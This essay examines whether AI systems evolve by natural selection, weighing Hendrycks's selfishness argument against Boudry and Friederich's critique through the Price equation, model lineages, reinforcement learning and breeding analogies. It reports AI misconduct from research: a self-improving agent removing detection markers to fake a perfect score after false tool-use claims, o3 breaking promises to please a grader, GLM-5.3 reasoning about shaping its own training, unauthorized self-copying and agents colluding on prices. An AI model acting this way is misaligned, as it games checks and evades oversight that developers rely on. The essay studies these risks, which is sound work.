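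Hendrycks's appendix uses an even broader meaning of "selfish", based on the spread of information. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is altruistic as an individual, but its relatives share much of its genetic information, so it is selfish from what Hendrycks calls the information-centered view. In this sense almost anything that selection favours is selfish, including the microbes that cooperated with one another. The claim that selection produces selfishness is then nearly true by definition, and we can infer little from it about how AI systems will treat people.

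Hendrycks's later definitions also differ. Lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024) describe selfishness as increasing self-propagation at the expense of others, without the earlier "often". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, refers to traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. The "others" in the slides could be rival AI systems. Influence is also different from spread, since a single system that ran a power grid could have more influence than a million copies of a chatbot.

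These differences matter for ordinary products:

| Example | Spreads at rivals' expense? | Harms people? | Aims to spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translation system that sells because it is more accurate | Yes | Not its users, though it may cost translators work | No |
| A recommendation algorithm that spreads because it is addictive | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent that hides its faults to avoid replacement | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |

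Hendrycks would often count the translation system as selfish if it left translators jobless. That harm is real, but many useful inventions have caused it too, and it is very different from an AI deceiving its owners. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that people will spread the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that few want ruthless assistants. He asked Hendrycks for a formal model that included these choices. Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps a system spread. But an addictive algorithm also pleases its users in the short run, so a popular system isn't necessarily good for them.

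Selfishness towards rival AI systems does not necessarily harm people either, and cooperation among the systems can harm them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Three AI models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. This was selfish towards the other sellers, but customers would have paid less than if it had kept the agreement.

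Hendrycks's conclusion therefore also requires that AI systems will compete with *people*, and that harming people will help those systems spread. This is most plausible if the systems control resources that people need and no longer depend on people for anything. Hendrycks compares this future with the position of gorillas, which few people want to harm but which human activities threaten with extinction. The comparison is a good reason for concern about very capable AI systems, but it depends on their being powerful and indifferent to people, and natural selection is only one way they could acquire those traits.

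## Instances, models and lineages as possible units of selection

Hendrycks writes about a population of AI systems but doesn't specify what counts as one member. A company might have 200 chatbot conversations running at once from one file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The file may be one version in a family of models, and the company may have added its own instructions and tools. The company has 200 AI systems if each conversation counts as one, but only one if the file does. The choice affects whether Lewontin's conditions hold, just as it did for single letters and longer stretches of DNA.

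### Identical copies

The smallest candidate unit of selection is the instance, one running copy of a model. If lineage A grows from 6,000 identical instances to 9,000 over one period while lineage B shrinks from 4,000 to 3,000, A's share of all instances rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

In the Price equation, each A instance has a trait value of 1 and each B instance has a value of 0, so the average value equals A's share. An A instance leaves 1.5 successors on average and a B instance 0.75, and the overall average is 1.2. The covariance is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.18, and dividing by 1.2 gives the whole change in A's share, +0.15. This change is entirely between lineages, since every instance in a lineage has the same trait value and the within-lineage term is therefore zero.

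That term would stay at zero even if A's instances left very different numbers of successors. Operators might shut down 3,000 of them and replace each of the others with three, but the instances with successors would have no trait that the others lacked. Copies of one model can still behave differently, because users ask them different things and the software usually picks words with some randomness. New copies don't inherit these differences, so selection can't act on them.

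Thousands of copies of one model may therefore be more like one large individual than a population. Janzen's proposal to count scattered dandelions as a single plant fits these copies better than it fits dandelions, which mutate. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note that instances with the same weights and infrastructure can also all fail together. They cite OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

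Copying without human help would not change this by itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that AI systems have already made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They call this "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to evolution. If the copies were identical, they would form a growing clone.

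A mixed population of instances of two unchanging models, A and B, meets Lewontin's conditions, as two strains of bacteria in a broth do. But once A has displaced B, change stops, as it does when one version of a computer virus replaces another. Instances of a single unchanging model are therefore not a Darwinian population, and instances of several such models are a marginal one.

Each model's share also depends on how one counts instances. Lo and Zhao define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a copy of a larger model counts as several instances. If a copy of B needs ten times as much computing power as a copy of A, A's share rises from 13% to 23% instead of from 60% to 75%. The ratio of A to B doubles either way, because the choice of unit doesn't affect relative growth rates as long as the copies stay the same size.

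### Instances that keep what they learn

Many AI agents store notes from earlier tasks and use them later. Suppose that half of A's 6,000 instances have stored a note with a useful shortcut. Each of these leaves two successors, while each of A's other instances leaves one, so A still grows to 9,000. B shrinks to 3,000 as before, and none of its instances has the note. The share of all instances with the note starts at 0.30, and how it changes depends on how operators make new instances.

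| How new instances start | Selection term | Transmission term | Share with the note in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| As copies that include the notes | +0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| From the original files, without notes | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |
| With the note added to every A instance | +0.20 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

The selection term now includes a part from selection within lineages. Of the +0.20, +0.125 comes from differences among A's instances and +0.075 from A's growth relative to B. This selection can have a lasting effect only if new instances copy the notes, in which case selection can continue and further notes can build on earlier ones.

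The table's last row resembles what Eric Drexler calls fleet learning in *The Resource Frame* (2026). Developers pool the experience of many instances and send the same update to all of them. The useful note spreads further than it would by selection alone, but the update makes A's instances identical again, which removes the variation that selection within a lineage needs.

Biologists use the term Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, for the inheritance of learned traits. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), also by Lo and Zhao, applies the term to AI systems that inherit learned improvements from earlier ones. Lewontin's conditions allow such inheritance. Rainey imagines a version in which parents' personal AI devices pass their algorithms on to the children's devices.

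Instances that copy their memories to their successors can form a Darwinian population. The population would be marginal if its members had only a few notes to pass on or were often reset by developers. It could become a clear case if many instances kept accumulating different memories over many rounds of copying.

### The software around a model

An agent usually consists of a model plus a system prompt, tools, stored files and the code that connects them. People can vary and copy the other parts without changing the model's weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accordingly propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, as well as the model itself. They were responding to *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller and colleagues also include the components of AI systems, their learning rules and the conditions of their deployment among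 the things that could evolve.

The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues isolate this kind of evolution because the agents differed only in their inherited prompts. The ancestral prompt was only an instruction to answer arithmetic questions. By the final rounds, prompts included "You are a silent calculator" in the market that charged for tokens and "Double-check your calculations" in the market that fined errors.

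Each run began with 20 founding prompts, and the experimenters tracked which ones still had descendants after 25 rounds. Some lineages disappear by chance, so random replacement serves as the baseline. Under random replacement, an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived, and the largest accounted for 32% of the final agents. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 1.3 survived, and the largest accounted for 93%. Selection best explains this difference, since agents turned over at almost the same rate in both conditions, about two per round.

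The agents' prompts were clearly a Darwinian population, at least in the laboratory. They varied, new prompts resembled their parents, and the prompts' effects on behaviour determined which agents went bankrupt. But the adaptations were simple, and the experimenters had set up the cycle of bankruptcy and replacement.

Outside the laboratory, users could do the selecting instead of experimenters, by copying what works for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who chose a model and a general approach to prompting it. Less successful users tended to imitate more successful ones, with some random variation. The population never settled on a single approach but kept fluctuating around a typical mix, so there was still variation for selection to act on.

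In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is plausible for an instance that leaves nothing behind when a conversation ends, but less convincing for the software around the model. In the simulated markets, the agents' results determined which prompts were passed on to the next agents. If deceptive prompts earned more, the same process would spread them.

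A complete agent is a less obvious unit of selection than its prompts and tools, because a company can move those to a new model. The model and this software then resemble the acacia tree and its ants, which work as a unit but reproduce separately. Drexler notes that some systems assemble dozens of models for a single task, which leaves no lasting entity that could have offspring. Whether prompts and tools are a clear or marginal case in practice depends on how often people copy them from successful users.

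### Fine-tuned variants

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a particular task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents the resulting models as a tree in which every model except the original has exactly one parent, as in asexual reproduction. A model made by merging the weights of several models has more than one parent, so it does not fit such a tree.

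*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Merges were rare. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 147 members spanning five generations. The original had 18 direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own, and one had many more than the other. Variants therefore differ in how many descendants they leave.

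Models also inherit traits. Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions, which list features such as tasks, languages and licences. Related models were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings were usually more like each other than like their parent.

Models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which would be surprising if the changes were random. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each fine-tuned version changes five at random. Each version then differs from the parent in five traits, and two siblings differ from each other in about ten. But if both versions change the same five traits in the same way, they match each other and still differ from the parent in five. Developers do seem to make similar changes. The licence changed in about 15% of parent–child pairs, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, broadly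 from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Fine-tuned models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English.

Such trends can arise without selection. Suppose ten multilingual models have two offspring each, and developers make all 20 offspring English-only. The selection term of the Price equation is zero because every parent had equally many offspring, so the whole change is in the transmission term. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures may explain the shift towards English. Those pressures could affect how developers modify models without affecting which models they choose to modify.

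Fine-tuned variants meet Lewontin's conditions if any inherited trait affects how many descendants a model has, which seems very likely. But they compete fairly weakly, since one developer's download doesn't prevent another's. Much of a model's success may also depend on its maker's reputation, which would lower S, the dependence of success on intrinsic character. The variants form a Darwinian population, though a marginal one on present evidence.

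### Model families and borrowed traits

Boudry and Friederich accept that families such as GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They agree that the models vary, that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a lineage, and that the market rewards some models and abandons others. But they object that these families are far from the paradigm case.

Digital copying is almost perfect, so copying errors are unlikely to supply much useful variation among AI systems. DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before proofreading and repair, according to Boudry and Friederich. The final mutation rate in cells with nuclei is at most about one in ten billion. Digital error rates depend on the equipment, but software can detect a damaged file and copy it again. Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for never saying what else would supply the variation.

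Lack of variation is a strong objection to saying that AI systems undergo natural selection if their offspring are copies, but a weaker one if their offspring are successor models. Copies of GPT-3 have very high fidelity (H) and almost no variation (V). GPT-3.5 resembles GPT-3 less closely than a copy would, so H is lower, but V is higher because developers deliberately make successive models different. A model family can therefore vary a lot even if copying never introduces any variation, though the amount depends on what developers choose to try.

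Borrowing between lineages is a bigger problem. In the paradigm case, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, which biologists call vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between separate lineages, as they can when AI developers adopt a rival's published methods or train models on another model's output. *PhyloLM* (2024), which reconstructs family trees from similarities between models, found that some of Google's models were very close to Anthropic's Claude 3 models on code. It suggests that similar training data, or data generated by another model, might explain this.

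To see the effect of borrowing in the two-lineage example, suppose A's models score 1 on some skill and B's score 0. As A's share grows from 0.60 to 0.75, the average score also rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If B's developer also borrows enough from A to raise B's score to 0.5, the average reaches 0.875, so the skill has spread further than lineage A has. But the lineages now differ by only half as much, so any further growth of A at B's expense raises the average by only half as much.

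Boudry and Friederich are right that borrowing techniques weakens selection among lineages. A borrowed technique may still spread because it works, so in such cases the technique is a better unit of selection than the lineage. Drexler similarly holds that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* instead takes the unit to be the "cognitive patterns" that influence a model's behaviour.

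Bacteria exchange genes widely, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, yet they evolve complex adaptations, so borrowing does not rule out serious evolution. Antibiotic resistance, for example, can spread between species on small rings of DNA. But a bacterium usually acquires only a few genes this way and inherits the rest from its parent cell, so lineages stay distinct in most respects. An AI developer, by contrast, can adopt a rival's entire architecture. Bacteria therefore show that some borrowing is compatible with the paradigm case, but not that AI lineages borrow little enough to qualify.

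### Designed leaps

Boudry and Friederich also expect AI systems to change through large designed leaps, including complete replacements, whether people or AI systems design them. Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps, though they note exceptions such as single mutations that produce an extra limb and the duplication of whole chromosomes.

Gradual evolution needs a smooth fitness landscape (high C), but a designer who can predict a change's effects doesn't need a gradual path. If the designer has already worked out most of the improvement, though, selection contributes less. A complete replacement may also inherit little from the model it replaces, which lowers H.

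None of this violates Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify where variation comes from or how large it must be. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this. The point is a good reply to the claim that AI models cannot undergo selection at all, but it leaves open whether selection could build anything complex.

Selection among model families is unlikely to produce much improvement from chance variation, because there are so few models. Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that 25 to 120 of these fit into a human generation. If ten families each released one model per cycle, 100 cycles would produce only 1,000 models. A useful change that arises by chance in one of every million new models would probably not appear among them. Such a population can improve quickly only if most of its new variants are already good, and then most of the improvement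 comes from the process that produces the variants. Model families are therefore marginal cases of natural selection, even though selection among them can have large economic effects.

### Developers

Companies that develop AI also vary, and some do better than others. Markets can eliminate firms as well as products. Boudry and Friederich give the example of the airline Pan Am, which went bankrupt partly because of costly legal settlements after one of its planes was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988. Airlines with poor security might become rarer in this way.

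Companies seldom have offspring. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which comes close to one firm producing another, but a firm founded this way may deliberately reject its parent's practices. More often, a successful company grows or buys its rivals. Competition can then reduce the number of firms without producing new variants to replace them. Luck, funding and access to customers also affect which firms survive, so S is fairly low.

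Developers are therefore marginal candidates at best. More depends on each developer than on each of the other candidates, because a developer that shuts down can end several model families and millions of running instances at once.

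## Training and design compared with natural selection

There are too few model families for selection among them to explain much of what AI systems can do. Their abilities come mostly from training, in which a developer's software adjusts one model over and over. Training, like evolution, builds complicated abilities out of many small changes, but small changes can accumulate without selection, as when a child learns to walk. Training is Darwinian only if something in it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

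### Gradient descent

A large model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which start out as random numbers. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts them by gradient descent. The program has the model predict each next word or part of a word in a batch of text. It then computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the predictions are, and the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and starts on another batch.

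Gradient descent doesn't have to test different versions of a model against each other, because it calculates which direction to change the weights to lower the loss. Suppose a model had only one weight, w, and its loss were (w − 5)². At w = 3 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 3.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. An evolutionary method might instead make ten copies of the model, change each copy's weight at random and keep the copies with the lowest loss.

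A model in training resembles a caterpillar, which "produces" at most one butterfly. Each version of the weights has one successor, so versions can't differ in fitness. The selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the transmission term accounts for all the change. Gradient descent, like natural selection, proceeds by small steps and so needs a fairly smooth landscape, but it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.

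### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection because it starts from a model's own varied attempts at a task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a common version in which the model writes several answers to each question, for example eight answers to each of 16 questions. A grader, often a simple program, scores every answer. The training software compares each score with the average for that question, then changes the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, that question has no effect. The changed model then writes new answers to new questions.

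Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation describes this process if one treats the possible answers as the population. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer and ω the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The equation doesn't divide by average fitness because ω always averages 1. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, because a given answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

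The equation shows how a trait can spread even if the grader ignores it. Suppose users suggest an answer with each question, and one training step raises the probability of right answers by a fifth and lowers the probability of wrong ones by a fifth.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Right, agrees with the suggestion | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Right, disagrees | 0.20 | 0.24 |
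| Wrong, agrees | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.44, although the grader checked only whether answers were right. The covariance of 0.04 accounts for the whole change.

The equation is true by definition and fits almost any shift in probabilities, so its fit does not make reinforcement learning natural selection. Answers also don't produce other answers. Viruses rely on outside machinery too, but a virus supplies the sequence that the cell copies. An answer only slightly changes the weights, together with 127 others in the same batch, and later answers come from the model as a whole.

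Because a model's answers all depend on the same weights, rewarding one also changes the probability of answers to questions that never came up in training. In natural selection, by contrast, a zebra's escape from a lion does not give similar zebras elsewhere more foals. Reinforcement learning therefore combines trial and error with directed correction, and the answers are at most a very marginal Darwinian population.

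### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some developers do use populations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Most changes can't be proven in practice to be improvements, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead.

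The search begins with one coding agent and then repeats three steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High test scores raise an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many children lowers it, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
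3. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the system raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had evolved better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs, among other things. All the evolution took place in the software around the underlying language model, which never changed.

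These agents are a Darwinian population because they differ, each inherits most of its parent's code, and some have more children than others. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always modified the most recent agent, so that each had a single successor. It did worse than the full system, which suggests that the branching population contributed to the improvement. However, the system also did worse when the original agent wrote every modification, so part of the gain apparently came from better agents being better at producing improvements.

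The search differs from natural selection in two other ways. A parent chooses its changes based on its failures, whereas mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs. People also wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't alter it.

Later systems changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

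### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection, learning and search in a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Each individual chooses between two actions. In any generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and the other leaves no offspring. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability p, and members of a lineage choose it with probability f. If each successful individual has m offspring, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

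log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed, so a lineage does better when its members are divided between the two actions.

Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, applied here to the lineage's choices and the odds in its environment. If the best behaviour is 0.8 and the inherited behaviour is 0.5, the loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats per generation (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Compared with a lineage that has the inherited behaviour, one with the best behaviour would typically grow about 21% more each generation and be nearly seven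 times as large after ten.

Suppose the environment changes, so that most of the population has the wrong behaviour and a few individuals have the right one. Under Darwinian adaptation, behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage takes over. Under Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn, closing a fraction λ of the remaining gap between their behaviour and the right one in each generation, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In the agent-directed version, the maladapted lineage first generates several variants of its behaviour and keeps the best one, then learns as before.

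Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations of a case in which the best behaviour changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and one individual in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a single variant closes at most half of it.

| | Generations to remove 90% of the regret | Generations to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
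| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the right behaviour is rare at the start. Each extra variant helps less than the last, since even the best of ten can close only half of the gap.

The ranking holds in the long run if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth regret just after the change. In the example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If the best behaviour instead moved from 0.5 to 0.8, learning would have to close more than 17.5%, so a rate of 10% would be too slow. Learning that is too slow can make long-run adaptation slower than it would be under selection alone, because the maladapted lineage loses its disadvantage as it improves, and selection stops replacing it.

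Agent-directed adaptation is also fast partly because of the model's assumptions. Learning and every variant always move towards the best behaviour, and the model leaves out mutation, which could supply the right behaviour if nobody had it. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of learning and search when they have a reliable guide, as gradient descent does when its loss measures the right thing.

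### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8 but the evaluator scores 0.7 highest. Search and learning then bring the lineage to 0.7, where it keeps losing about 0.026 nats per generation. Generating more variants only gets it there sooner. A worse target can leave a lineage worse off than not adapting. If the evaluator scored 0.3 highest, a lineage that started at 0.5 would see its loss rise from 0.19 to 0.53 nats per generation, even as its measured performance kept improving.

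Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents sometimes claimed to have used tools when they had not, so the researchers added markers to the records to detect these false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because it acts on actual reproduction rather than on the evaluator's score. Once the misguided lineage has settled at 0.7, however, a lineage with the best behaviour would typically need about 360 generations to grow from one in 10,000 of the population to half.

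Natural selection can correct a bad evaluator only if the behaviour that spreads is also the behaviour people want, because "best" here means only what reproduces most. If an evaluator rewarded honesty but customers preferred flattery, the same mathematics would describe selection slowly undoing the training.

### Traits that the grader ignores

Training with an accurate grader can still spread traits that nobody intended. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user. The grader rewarded right answers, whether or not they matched the hint. Depending on the training run, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

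After 100 training steps, the models trained with hints that were correct at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. The other models, including those trained without hints, were largely unaffected by them. The changes matched the sums from the Price equation to within 0.033, though this mainly confirms that the researchers estimated the terms well.

Soubki and colleagues describe such traits as hitchhikers and compare them to the floppy ears that appeared in foxes bred for tameness. The comparison is loose for the hints, because following them itself brought reward. Each question had four options, so following a hint that is right half the time earns more than guessing. A computer simulation in the same study is a better example. In it, some answers had a trait that did not affect their reward. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined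 when it was more common among bad ones.

### Reward-seeking

A model can also come to respond to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want.

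To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers trained the models on these claims instead of putting them in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize a test.

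They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

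The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. The documents therefore didn't teach it to break promises, but they showed that it would mostly keep them if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues have evidence that later versions are not simply absorbing the documents better. It comes from 14 coding tests in which the documents described trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's preferences in the documents conflicted with those of users or developers, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend varied from test to test. When the conflict was between users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate comparison,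 a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

None of this required competing models that reproduce. The o3 versions are successive stages of one model, and the tendency grew because training changed its weights. Unintended traits can therefore spread through a model's behaviour without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich's argument that AI systems are far from the paradigm case is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because a system could come to prioritise the grader's approval over its developers' wishes without ever competing with another system.

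### Why general strategies spread

Reward-seeking might spread because it works in many settings. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a simple mathematical model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can then be reinforced as often as a general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward. If the same 1,000 steps are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick specific to one kind gets about ten chances to be reinforced, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough.

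Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, later introduced a more formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This is awkward for developers, who usually vary training tasks to make a model's skills more general.

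In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, what an AI learns depends both on how well a pattern of thinking does in training and on how likely that pattern was before training reinforced it. A strategy that would earn high reward may never appear if the AI hardly ever tries it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could do about equally well, with it being far from certain that any of them will arise.

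Experiments also differ on how far a learned trait spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but in ordinary use it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal model. It complied with them only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. This fits the idea that the model had learned a strategy for dealing with graders rather than a general willingness to do harm.

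Desirable traits can spread too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in honesty, fairness and similar traits into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including some in areas the extra training had not covered. Developers can therefore use the same spillover that produces unintended traits to influence behaviour they can't train for directly. Reward-seeking remains a difficulty, since a model could score well on many such tests by learning what the graders reward.

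### Models that reason about their own training

Training can have larger effects than developers expect. Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from further training on more varied tasks. Z.ai deliberately included exercises in finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit such flaws grew faster than the company had anticipated. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of this ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

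In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. OpenAI had also seen models reason about tests and training by the end of reinforcement learning, sometimes so elaborately that researchers couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

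Such reasoning could protect a goal that the grader would penalize if the model acted on it. If the model instead gives the answer the grader prefers, training has nothing to correct, and the goal may survive into the next version. The goal would then persist because of its own effects, somewhat as a gene does. The model would not need to outcompete other models for this to happen, although a developer who later copied the model would also copy the goal.

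## Selection by people and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that people still choose which AI systems to build, keep and copy. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this is enough to make the systems selfish. In their view, selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no foresighted agent chooses what reproduces.

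### What breeders select for

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin discussed selection by breeders before he introduced natural selection. Breeders work towards a goal in methodical selection, while in unconscious selection people keep the animals or plants they like best and change the breed without planning to. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, and also when nobody chooses.

Whether people do the selecting still affects what evolves. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, so they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Suppose half the dogs in a kennel are docile, half are aggressive, and pups take after their parents. If the breeder lets each docile dog have three pups and each aggressive dog one, the docile share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the same dogs ran wild and the aggressive ones took most of the food, each aggressive dog might have three pups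 and each docile dog one, and the docile share would fall to 0.25. The selection term of the Price equation is +0.25 in the kennel and −0.25 in the wild.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control becomes feral and is again subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich consider present AI systems domesticated. GPT-5 did not arise because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and copied itself with small changes. Even when developers use evolutionary search, they decide when to start it, when to stop it and what to release. They also have reasons to discard systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

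Hendrycks discusses the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix and, by Boudry and Friederich's account, sets it aside as having little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction makes no difference to Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The claim that AI systems undergo selection needs only those conditions, while the claim that selection produces selfishness relies on animals such as lions and cuckoos, whose traits evolved under blind selection. The criticism is fair, and Hendrycks needs a further reason to expect AI systems to evolve like lions rather than like domesticated animals such as spaniels.

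Boudry and Friederich emphasize that domestication does not guarantee safety. The people who control reproduction select the traits they prefer, and those traits may be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to its owner. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely, so those systems would be domesticated too.

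AI systems that escaped human control would not necessarily undergo blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very capable AI systems would plan their own successors. They see this as continuing a trend, which Dennett also called de-Darwinization, in which people have brought the reproduction of livestock and the development of culture under deliberate control. Such planning could plausibly replace blind selection for one AI system without rivals. But if several systems each designed their successors carefully, none of them would control the competition among them, just as two armies that plan their weapons with foresight can still end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

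### Competition, aircraft and reactors

Human developers face the same difficulty if, as Hendrycks argues, competition leaves them little real choice. Boudry and Friederich reply by citing two technologies that became safer despite economic and national competition.

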